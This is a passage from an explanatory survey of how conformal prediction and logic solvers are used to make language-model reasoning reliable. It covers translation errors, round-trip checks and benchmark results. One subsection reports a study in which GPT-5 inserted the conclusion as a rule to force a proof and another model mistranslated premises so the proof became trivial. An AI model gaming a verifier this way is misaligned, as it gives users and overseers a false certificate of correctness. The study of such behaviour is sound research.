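The studies used different models and graders, so most of these figures aren't directly comparable. But Hittesdorf and colleagues tested both scoring methods on the same solutions by GPT-5-mini, 81.2% of which were entirely correct before filtering. Both methods raised the share of error-free outputs to just under 90%, but the trained scorer kept nearly twice as many claims. Scoring by repetition deleted more than half of them. With a 94% target, it deleted all 12 claims of one correct solution because the solution used Vieta's formulas, a method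 the model rarely used when it solved the problem again. The trained scorer kept nine of those claims.

An empty answer counts as error-free, so a program could meet a 90% target by deleting everything in 90% of answers. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a guarantee that in 90% of cases the answer will include every true claim the model would have made. On MATH, this version removed only 7% of the claims and left an average of 0.5 wrong claims per answer.

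Mo and colleagues report that 91.7% of their program's outputs on the physics problems met their scientific standard, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 alone. Only 50.1% of the final answers were correct, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, so most of the improvement was in the steps. The program needed 2.3 times as much computation and took 53 seconds per problem. These results call for caution because some numbers in the paper are inconsistent. For example, the accuracy on mechanics problems is 52.3% in the text and 54.4% in a table.

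### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the graded ones, and this assumption breaks easily. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated a cut-off from graded GPT-4 claims and applied it to the output of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially on MATH. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the graded answers restored the target rate, but many more answers came out empty.

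The guarantee can also fail when the same model runs with different settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions, where it returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. With the same settings throughout, the sets for eight small models included the right option 90.2% of the time on average. The researchers then calculated the cut-offs for including an option at a different temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, or with the model's parameters stored at a different precision. The average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst mismatch. On other models and datasets the effect was sometimes mild or even reversed, so a fixed allowance cannot correct for it. A university that switches its chatbot to a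 newer model should therefore grade a new set of answers.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across all questions. Suppose 80% of students ask about prerequisites and get error-free answers 98% of the time, while the other 20% ask about transferring credits and get them only 58% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, as the guarantee requires, but a student who asks about transferring credits has a 42% chance of getting an answer with an error. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn about this kind of uneven reliability. A university could grade each type of question separately, but it would need enough graded answers for every type.

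The graders decide what counts as correct. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) notes that MATH provides one official solution to each problem, but other chains of steps can also be correct, so someone has to judge which ones are acceptable. If the university's staff grade from last year's handbook, the guarantee covers only agreement with that handbook.

A language model draws the graph, so the graph may also contain errors. The lower limit holds even for a bad graph if people grade the partial arguments themselves, but the number of partial arguments can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also tried a scheme that needs less grading, in which people grade each claim once, assuming its ancestors are true, and rely on the graph for the rest. If the graph lacks an arrow, the program can delete a necessary step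 without anyone noticing. On MATH, cut-offs from this scheme still met the targets when people judged whole arguments. The researchers checked ten graphs from each of two models. All ten of GPT-4o's met the definition, but only four of Llama 3.1 70B's did. GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions. The solutions in the study by Hittesdorf and colleagues averaged only about seven claims, so success on MATH is weak evidence about derivations with thousands of steps.

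### Comparison with a deductive guarantee

The guarantees of formal proof and conformal prediction are both theorems with conditions, and neither theorem can establish that its conditions hold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that formal proofs typically fail through unnoticed mistranslation, and that conformal prediction typically fails when the kind of cases changes.

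| | Deductive guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The conclusion is true whenever the rules are | At least a chosen share of filtered answers contain no errors |
| Main conditions | The rules are true and cover the case, and the translation is correct | New cases resemble the graded ones, and the graders are right |
| A single answer | Correct if the conditions hold | May be one of the exceptions, with nothing to mark it |
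| Evidence for an outsider | A certificate for each answer | The grades and the calculation of the cut-off |
| Human work | Writing rules and updating them | Grading answers, and grading again after a change |
| What the user loses | Answers to questions outside the rules | True claims that the filter deletes |

The statistical method costs little to run. Rubin-Toles and colleagues spent less than $5 on model queries for 50 graded solutions, and less than 10 cents on each new one. The main work is grading. Hittesdorf and colleagues needed two people with a strong background in mathematics to check about 1,500 claims and the links between them. For the timetable, writing five rules takes less work than grading 100 answers, and the solver deletes nothing. No rules exist for a question such as whether Algorithms is worth taking, but graders could still judge the chatbot's claims.

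Formal checking can also be combined with a statistical guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses Lean to check answers and limits the error rate among those it accepts. The limit applies only to answers for which the check returns a result. When a small language model translated the mathematics into Lean, too few answers had a result for the strictest version of the method to certify anything. With a specialized model, the check returned a result for 79% of answers, and the strictest version succeeded on 17 of 20 splits of the data.

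## Systems that combine a language model with a solver

In a combined system, a language model and a solver each do part of the work. The case for such systems rests on three premises:

1. The formulas mean the same as the text.
2. The solver is sound.
3. The final answer in words means the same as the solver's result.

If all three hold, the user gets a correct explanation, relative to the rules.

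The solver's soundness is the safest premise, especially if each result comes with a certificate. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that solvers for formulas with arithmetic rewrite their input before they start, so a certificate has to justify the rewriting as well as the deductions. The other two premises concern fidelity, which is agreement in meaning between words and formulas. A language model usually handles both the translation of text into formulas (called autoformalization) and the narration of the solver's result in ordinary text. No theorem guarantees that it does either correctly.

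### How errors in translation and narration add up

Suppose the model translates 90% of questions correctly and narrates 95% of results correctly. In the worst case, the two kinds of error affect different questions, so 15% of questions suffer one or the other:

$$P(\text{both steps correct}) \;\ge\; 1 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.85$$

If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If every narration error fell on a question that the model had already mistranslated, it would be 90%. Only the 85% holds without any assumption about how the errors are related. A perfect solver can't raise that figure, because it would still be solving the wrong formula whenever the model mistranslated the question. The 90% and 95% come from tests, so the result is a statistical guarantee at best.

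The guarantee falls quickly if the model has to translate the rules as well. If the question and each of five rules have a 2% chance of being mistranslated, and narration has the same 5% chance of error, the guarantee is 83%. With 50 rules, the chances of error add up to more than 100% and the calculation guarantees nothing. It therefore helps to have people check the rules once, so that the model only has to translate the question each time. Showing users how the system has translated their question also helps. If they correct eight out of ten mistranslations, the translation error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the guarantee rises to 93%.

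### Translating a whole problem

In the best-known early systems, the language model translated the whole problem into formulas. One puzzle in *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) was about the order of five books on a shelf. The model represented each book's position as a number from 1 to 5 and translated "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" as blue_book > yellow_book. A solver then found an order that satisfied all the clues, and a third step put the result into words. When the solver couldn't parse a formula, the model tried again using the error message. On average over five sets of problems, the system's accuracy was 39.2% higher than that of a language model answering directly, and 18.4% higher than that of one using a chain of thought.

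Error messages help only with formulas that the solver can't run. If the model had written "<" instead of ">", the solver would have found an order for the books and reported it without an error message.

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each problem into logical formulas ten times. A theorem prover used each translation to determine whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and the system chose the most common answer. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems in short sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 points more than with a chain of thought. The improvement came from the prover, since models that wrote the formulas and then answered without it did no better than when they answered directly.

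On FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance. In one problem, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge because the formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person, the kind of gap a language model fills without mentioning it.

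*Know Your Limits* (2026) found the same difference in legal text. Language models often classified a statement as entailed by a contract when the solver did not, because the formulas lacked an assumption needed to derive the statement. The models scored higher, but some of their answers relied on assumptions not in the contract. A person who wants a valid explanation of a contract needs to see those assumptions, so on such problems a language model can give a worse explanation than the solver even though its answers are more accurate.

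### TRACE-CS

TRACE-CS, the course scheduler by Vasileiou and Yeoh, leaves much less for the language model to translate. A program builds the rules from the university's catalog and degree requirements, and each rule has a short English label that describes it. The system answers a question in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 identifies the courses, the semesters, and whether the question asks for each course to be in the schedule or out of it. If a student asks "Why not Data Structures instead of Statistics?", it takes the semester to be the one that now contains Statistics.
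2. The student confirms that the system has understood the question.
3. A program turns these details into a formula, and a solver finds a minimal set of rules that explains the answer.
4. GPT-4.1 receives the labels of those rules, along with the schedule and course descriptions, and writes a reply.

The researchers compared this with GPT-4.1 alone, which received the schedule, the course descriptions, all the rules and a few example questions with correct explanations. The table breaks down the results for the 550 questions.

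| Courses in the question | Correct: TRACE-CS | Correct: GPT-4.1 | Words: TRACE-CS | Words: GPT-4.1 | Seconds: TRACE-CS | Seconds: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62.0% | 65 | 130 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 100% | 56.0% | 63 | 152 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 52.0% | 103 | 165 | 15.9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 100% | 46.5% | 122 | 191 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| All | 100% | 54.1% | 82 | 159 | 14.7 | 4.3 |

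TRACE-CS took more than three times as long, which the researchers attribute to the solver, but its explanations were about half the length. In an earlier 100-question test, Vasileiou and Yeoh found that GPT-4 alone gave correct explanations 44% of the time without examples and 49% with them.

The researchers graded the explanations themselves and could often have told from the length which system had written each one. The score also doesn't measure how often a student would have to correct a misread question. The main weakness is the GPT-4.1 baseline. A current reasoning model would probably score far higher, though there would still be no proof that the rules it cited were the ones blocking the course.

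The design suits a university because the same rules apply to everyone. People can check the rules and labels once, and the model then only has to fill in a few details about each question. A student with a contract dispute has no knowledge base of rules and labels that people have already checked.

### Checking and repairing an explanation

A combined system can also start from an explanation in ordinary words and use a prover to check it. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, built a system of this kind called Faithful-Refiner. A simple case is the claim that if a woman is playing the violin, she is playing an instrument. The explanation is "A violin is an instrument". Faithful-Refiner works as follows:

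1. A language model works out the grammar of each sentence and translates it into formulas for Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean.
2. The model checks words like "all" and "some" against common knowledge, and uses Isabelle's error messages to correct malformed formulas.
3. Several provers try to derive the conclusion. If one succeeds, the system keeps only the sentences that its proof used. This shortens the explanation, though it may not make it minimal.
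4. If none succeeds, the model drafts a proof in small steps and the provers try each one. The model then revises the explanation to fix the step that failed, and the process starts again, up to ten times.

The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 on 100 problems from each of three datasets. The last column gives the results for Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system from the same group, also run with DeepSeek-V3.

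| Problems | Sentences per explanation | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Model calls per repair | Earlier system after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 41% | 95% | 9.5 | 69% |
| QASC (science questions) | usually 2 | 17% | 90% | 20.2 | 38% |
| WorldTree (science questions) | 1 to 16 | 7% | 73% | 25.3 | 31% |

The low starting figures don't mean that most of the original explanations were bad. Some failed only because the model had written malformed formulas, and others left out facts that any reader would supply. When Quan and colleagues told the model only that the proof had failed, instead of exactly which step had failed, the final figure for WorldTree dropped from 73% to 41%.

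Contradictory formulas would make every explanation pass, because a contradiction entails any conclusion. Faithful-Refiner tests for this by replacing the conclusion with False and running the provers to try to derive it. If they succeed, the formulas contradict each other and the model has to revise them. Formulas that pass this test may still be contradictory, because the provers may have stopped before finding a proof.

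### Whether the repairs are true

A prover accepts any premises that entail the conclusion, including false ones. In one QASC problem, the task was to explain why some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. The original explanation included the premise that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, but it did not connect "envelope" with "coating". The model added the reasonable premise that an envelope can be considered a type of coating, and the proof succeeded. The proof would also have succeeded if the model had added the false premise that all viruses have a coating of phospholipids.

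The best evidence on this comes from the earlier system. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had people check the repaired explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The checkers found no false statements for e-SNLI or WorldTree. For QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained one, or about one explanation per model. One such statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods. A few explanations, mostly for WorldTree, just repeated the claim in other words.

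So the added premises in this test were mostly true. But the test was easy because the science questions came with their correct answers, so the model only had to defend true conclusions. If someone asks the system to justify a false conclusion, any valid explanation must have at least one false premise, and the repair process pushes the model to add one. For example, the model could repair the chatbot's explanation about the credit cap by falsely adding that Algorithms would put the student over it. TRACE-CS avoids this because it can cite only rules already in the knowledge base.

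The share of explanations that pass is also a poor measure of the formulas' quality. When Quan and colleagues removed the check on words like "all" and "some" from the DeepSeek-V3 version, the share that passed changed by at most three percentage points, but people who inspected a sample of the formulas found more errors involving those words.

### Using a language model to guide the search

In both designs, a mistake by the language model can lead to a wrong explanation. If the model only suggests where the prover should look, a mistake only slows the search. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki built such a system for syllogisms, which are arguments made of statements like "all a are b" and "some a are not b". Each knowledge base had about 40 statements, with made-up words for the terms.

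The researchers trained one language model to pick out the statements needed for a proof, and another to suggest a formula for a proof by contradiction. The prover first tries the selected statements. If it finds no proof, it starts again with the whole knowledge base. The suggested formulas affect only the order in which it looks for contradictions. The system therefore remains sound and complete however badly the language models do, as long as the program discards any selected statements that aren't in the knowledge base before the prover starts. The models often included such statements when they made a wrong selection.

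On just over 2,000 problems, the prover alone took about 500,000 steps on average. With help from the language models, it took about 250. The average stayed below about 1,300 even with models trained without the shortest types of argument, although these models made more mistakes on those types.

This probably overstates the practical benefit. The count leaves out the time the language models take, and the prover was a basic one that tries possibilities in no particular order. Finding a chain of "all" statements is like finding a route through a network, which standard algorithms do by following each link at most once. The test also used only conclusions that have a proof. When a conclusion has no proof, the prover has to search the whole knowledge base anyway.

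### Using a solver when the model is unsure

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) let the language model do most of the reasoning. The model writes a proof in steps, notes which statements each step relies on, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". It then translates each step separately, and a prover checks whether the step follows from those statements. The system keeps a "true" or "false" answer. If the answer was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from the original statements and the steps that passed.

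This works because the models seldom gave the opposite of the right answer. They usually erred by answering "uncertain" when a proof existed, as several models did in the ProLong test. About 93% of their steps passed the check, but they often stopped before reaching the conclusion. Over four datasets and five models, the prover corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. Letting the prover also overrule "true" and "false" answers did slightly more harm than good.

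The prover replaced an answer with a wrong one 52 times. In 41 of these cases, the formulas were contradictory, for example after the model had misread "either … or". A test like Faithful-Refiner's could catch some of these contradictions. The system also does not guarantee a "true" or "false" answer that came from the model, even if most of the model's steps passed. Canoğlu and Qara therefore recommend translating the whole problem for users who need a certificate, and their own method for users who mainly want accuracy.

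### When a solver helps

Canoğlu and Qara also ran the two 2023 systems with their five models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. The table gives average accuracy. In "whole translation", the model translated the entire problem with the researchers' own program, and a prover answered it.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Whole translation | Model first, prover if unsure |
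|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (natural English) | 80.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProofWriter (short generated sentences) | 87.0% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| ProverQA (6 to 9 steps) | 65.0% | 73.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| PrOntoQA (simple deductions) | 99.5% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three years after LINC, whole translation still beat a chain of thought on ProofWriter but not on FOLIO. The gain on ProofWriter ranged from 3 points for GPT-5 Nano to 22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On PrOntoQA, the models already did well without translation. The chains of thought in this comparison were short, and most of the models were small and inexpensive, so the strongest reasoning models would probably gain less.

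*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) concludes that a solver helps when a problem requires a large search but little unstated knowledge. He and Wang tested GPT-4o on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. A puzzle with six houses and six features has more than 10^17 possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote a program for a constraint solver. CodeLlama, a much smaller model, solved 35.2% with the solver, more than GPT-4o did without it.

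On EntailmentBank, where the model has to combine science facts written in ordinary English, using a solver cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had no worked example of how to translate these problems into Prolog, the programming language used. Without an example, it also solved only 28.9% of the house puzzles with Prolog. But the result is consistent with those for FOLIO and for general knowledge. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) tested a small model on questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. The model scored 60.6% with a chain of thought and 54.5% with a solver, and Chen attributes the difference to translation. The da Vinci question requires almost no search once the model knows when the two painters lived.

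Stronger models benefit less from symbolic help. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), a symbolic program added suggestions for checking software to those from a language model. This let the system solve 36 more problems with Llama-3.1-8B, 22 more with Qwen2.5-7B and 15 more with GPT-OSS-20B, but no more with GPT-OSS-120B, which found the same facts by itself. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) likewise predicts that a solver won't be worth using when a model can already answer in one short call.

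Developers can also let the model decide whether to use a solver. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains models to write and run solver programs while they reason. In one example, the task is to count the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of four and six. This translates to 4x + 6y = 50, where x and y are whole numbers, and a solver finds all four answers. A reasoning model could list them just as easily, but with dozens of box sizes and limits on each, running a program would be safer.

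A solver's cost per answer also depends on how often people can reuse it. *ReaComp* (2026) used language models to write solvers for a whole class of programming problems. Those solvers then ran without further calls to a model. On problems that needed up to 20 operations in a row, the solvers together solved 84.7%, while a coding agent that worked on each problem separately solved 24.9% and cost $224. A university could also reuse a solver many times, because thousands of students ask about the same rules. For a single question about a contract, someone would have to translate and check all the rules to get one answer. That may still be worth doing if the answer has to pass an audit, even when a reasoning model alone would have been just as accurate.

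## Errors in translating text into logic

A combined system can prove something about a user's problem only if its formulas mean the same as the user's text. Suppose a university handbook has the rule "An adviser must approve every timetable." Dr. Lee has approved only Ana's timetable, and Dr. Park has approved only Ben's. There are no other advisers or timetables. Has the university followed its rule?

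The answer depends on the translation. Let A(p, t) stand for "adviser p has approved timetable t", ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one".

| Reading | Formula | Solver's result | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each timetable needs some adviser's approval | ∀t ∃p A(p, t) | The university followed the rule | Lee approved Ana's timetable and Park approved Ben's |
| One adviser has to approve all the timetables | ∃p ∀t A(p, t) | The university broke the rule | Lee did not approve Ben's timetable and Park did not approve Ana's |

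A proof checker would accept both proofs, because both are correct. The results differ only because they come from different interpretations of the sentence, and the solver never receives the sentence. An exception missing from the text, such as a dean's waiver, can reverse a result in the same way.

### Mistakes a machine can and cannot catch

A program can reject a formula with a missing bracket. If advisers and timetables have different types, a type check can also reject a formula in which a timetable approves an adviser. But the program can't detect that someone has written "Ben tutors Ana" instead of "Ana tutors Ben", since both are students.

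*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) classifies the mistakes that a well-formed translation can still contain. The examples below apply some of them to R1 (¬a ∨ d), the rule that Algorithms in semester 2 requires Data Structures in semester 1. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Mistake | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | ¬d ∨ a | Anyone who takes Data Structures in semester 1 takes Algorithms in semester 2 |
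| Wrong connective | a ∧ d | The student takes both courses |
| Dropped condition | d | The student takes Data Structures in semester 1 |
| Conclusion entered as a rule | ¬a | The student does not take Algorithms |
| Missing rule | (none) | Algorithms has no prerequisite |

The formulas *d* and *a* ∧ *d* both contradict R2, so a consistency test would catch them. The other mistakes contradict nothing.

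A successful proof doesn't show that the translation was right either. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. The correct version requires the set to be nonempty and concludes that the function's value at some point x is at least as high as its value at every point y. Another version omits the nonempty requirement, which makes it false. A third swaps the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts all three statements as well formed, and a prover would quickly prove the trivial one.

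### How often well-formed formulas are wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Beyond Compilation*. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed (it compiled) and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded its meaning at least 9 out of 10. In October 2026 the researchers added two newer models, using GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The table covers five of these systems, along with a version of GPT-5.2 whose only help was compiler error messages.

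| System | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and drafting tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Across the original eight systems, the gap between the two rates ranged from 1.3 percentage points for Gemini to 29.5 for GPT-5.2 with all its tools. A system can have a small gap and still not be useful. Gemini failed to produce a well-formed statement more than 70% of the time.

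The judges made mistakes too. Three people reviewed all 67 of the fully equipped GPT-5.2's translations that compiled but didn't pass, and a majority judged 13 of them right and 54 wrong. An expert who checked 70 of the passing translations found 67 right. Together, these checks suggest that about 61% of that system's translations had the right meaning.

GPT-5.2 produced more correct translations when it was given compiler error messages, but it also produced nearly as many new wrong ones. Without tools, it compiled 54 statements, of which 45 passed. With error messages, it compiled 203, of which 127 passed, so 82 more translations passed and 67 more compiled but failed. A model can make a statement compile by changing its meaning. Translations that took more steps to repair were less likely to pass. The pass rate was 82.9% for those that took one or two steps and 11.5% for those that took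 19 to 24.

One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation did not require the matrices to be invertible. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. The translated statement is therefore false, but Gemini and one of the three human reviewers each gave it 10 out of 10.

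The newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, and then GPT-6.1 Sol, review the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that compiled but failed. They found real errors in only four and attributed the other failures to the judge, to faulty textbook statements or to both. The translators' true error rate is still unknown, because Claude reviewed some of its own translations, nobody reviewed the translations that passed, the review process had missed about one error in six in an earlier test, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training.

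A judge that is good enough for weak translators becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a share e of the compiled translations are wrong, and the judge passes a share m of the wrong ones and fails a share f of the right ones. The share of failed translations that really are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

If m and f are both 10%, the share of flagged translations that are wrong is 79% when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. In the 1% case, a person checking the translations the judge flags would spend most of the time on correct ones.

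### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Contracts leave more unsaid than mathematics textbooks do. *Know Your Limits*, the study of legal text mentioned earlier, relabeled several hundred pairs of a contract clause and a claim by strict entailment. Seventy-one claims originally labeled as following from the clause became undetermined, as did 18 originally labeled as contradicted by it. One clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose. The two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

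Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported an entailment that was not there in 20.3% of all cases when it judged the text directly. A solver using the same model's formulas did so in 3.9%. But the solver missed somewhat more real entailments, 5.4% compared with 2.5% for direct judgment, and it missed 21.5% when using DeepSeek-V3.2's formulas.

When a text lacks an assumption that a conclusion needs, the solver withholds the conclusion only if the translation does not add that assumption. In one case, the model translated a contract clause about returning materials and added permissions and obligations that were not in the contract. A solver applies such additions like any other rule. The researchers also asked five models to work out the solver's result themselves, and all five reported definite conclusions where the real solver found none, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%. Developers should therefore run the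 solver rather than rely on a model to predict its result.

It is better to withhold the conclusion when the other party might dispute the assumption, or when the user needs to know what the contract itself guarantees. If nobody would object to the assumption, drawing the conclusion is more useful. For example, lawyers take for granted that a contractual duty does not require anyone to break the law, and a system that rejected every conclusion based on this would be of little use. The researchers propose that the solver find the smallest set of missing assumptions that would settle the question, and that a lawyer accept or reject them. For the clause on confidential information, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

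### Whether models bend formulas to get a proof

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could change the formulas until a proof succeeds. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English, running each test three times. In some runs they told the model which answer to prove, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

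When a model wrote everything in one pass, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 124 proofs of wrong answers, and it found a mistranslation in 29. The share was higher with the hint (34.7%) than without it (16.0%).

The results changed when the model first wrote the formulas and then, in a separate step, had to prove the conclusion without altering them. GPT-5 added rules in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analyzed, the added rule was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the formulas, but in the first step it sometimes mistranslated the premises. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most in the last summer Olympics, without saying that the Tokyo Games were the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly,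 could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as a rule, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise and the conclusion the same formula, which made the proof trivial.

A program that compares the formulas before and after the proof can catch GPT-5's additions, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. The evidence that one-pass cheating is rare is also limited. It comes from those 29 mistranslations and from four cases, left after the researchers removed faulty problems, in which a model proved both an answer and its opposite. The classifying model also missed some errors, including one where "a design by Max" had been translated as a design that Max adores.

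### Translating back

A round trip is one way to check a translation when there is no correct formula to compare it with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a model turn a Texas law into a formula, describe that formula in English, and turn the description into a second formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were logically equivalent. If they were not, a model identified the faulty step and repaired it, up to three times.

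| Laws | Translator | Model that found the faulty step | Formulas agreed at first | Agreed after repair | Model calls per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 7.2 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 14.6 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% | 7.9 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 9.5 |
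| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 26.4 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% | 6.1 |

Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it appears from these figures. If the first formula leaves out an exception, an accurate description of that formula leaves it out too, and so does the second formula. The round trip therefore tests the first translation only indirectly, presumably by detecting laws that are hard to translate and so tend to cause errors at more than one step.

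One researcher checked 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were accurate and one had a small error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were accurate and three had small errors, so most of the failures came from later steps in the round trip. For example, some descriptions restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. A separate program that compared the English texts found a change of meaning in about 16% of the laws that passed, though that program is unreliable on legal language.

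### Testing consequences

A correct formula should have the same consequences as the text. R1 implies that a student who skips Data Structures in semester 1 can't take Algorithms in semester 2. The reversed formula ¬d ∨ a doesn't entail this, so a solver can detect the mistake. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, a language model writes statements that should follow from the text and others that should not, and Lean tests each one against the formula.

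The researchers tried testing consequences on mathematical statements they had deliberately altered. The method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones. A language model that judged the translations directly caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Testing consequences required 26 times the resources of type checking, or 8 times with more selective testing. The paper reports some figures inconsistently, giving the detection rate for type checking as 41.2% in one place and 11.4% in another.

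The method also has a theoretical flaw. It counts two statements as equivalent if each is provable from the other with the help of Lean's library. Any two theorems meet this condition, since each is provable from the library alone. The method can therefore distinguish the correct maximum theorem from the trivial one only because its prover stops after 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar test by requiring each proof to use the statement it started from. The flaw doesn't affect a university's rules, which aren't provable from any library.

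Ambiguous text is still a problem for either kind of subject. If a model takes the adviser rule to mean a single adviser, it will write tests that fit that reading, and the wrong formula will pass them all.

### Generating several translations

In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 translated each puzzle from a law school admission test into logic 20 times, each time from a new plan. A solver discarded every translation that left no possible answer or more than one, and the system chose the most common answer among the rest. It solved 78.4% of the puzzles, compared with 45.1% when nothing was discarded. Each puzzle took at least 40 calls to the model, and up to 80 if every translation needed two repairs.

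Stronger models gained less. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 83.0% with a chain of thought to 93.8% with ten translations per puzzle. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% without the method and 95.4% with it.

A wrong translation is kept if it happens to allow exactly one answer, and a misreading that the model makes often can win the vote. The method also depends on knowing that exactly one of the listed answers is right. That holds for exam questions, but a student asking about a timetable has no such list. If a sentence is ambiguous, voting picks the more common reading and hides the ambiguity.

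### Asking the user

Only the person who wrote a sentence can say for certain which reading they intended. In TRACE-CS, the student confirms the system's interpretation of a question before the solver starts. But if the interpretation is shown as an English paraphrase, it may be as ambiguous as the original. For example, "An adviser must approve every timetable" accurately describes both formulas at the start of this section.

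Showing a case where the formulas give different results would be clearer. A solver can find one by searching for a situation where one formula is true and the other false. The system could then describe the approvals by Lee and Park and ask whether they satisfy the rule, which a staff member could answer without knowing any logic. This takes people's time, and their judgments are not fully reliable. When Zhang and colleagues had people review translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of them.

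### Whether anyone can certify fidelity

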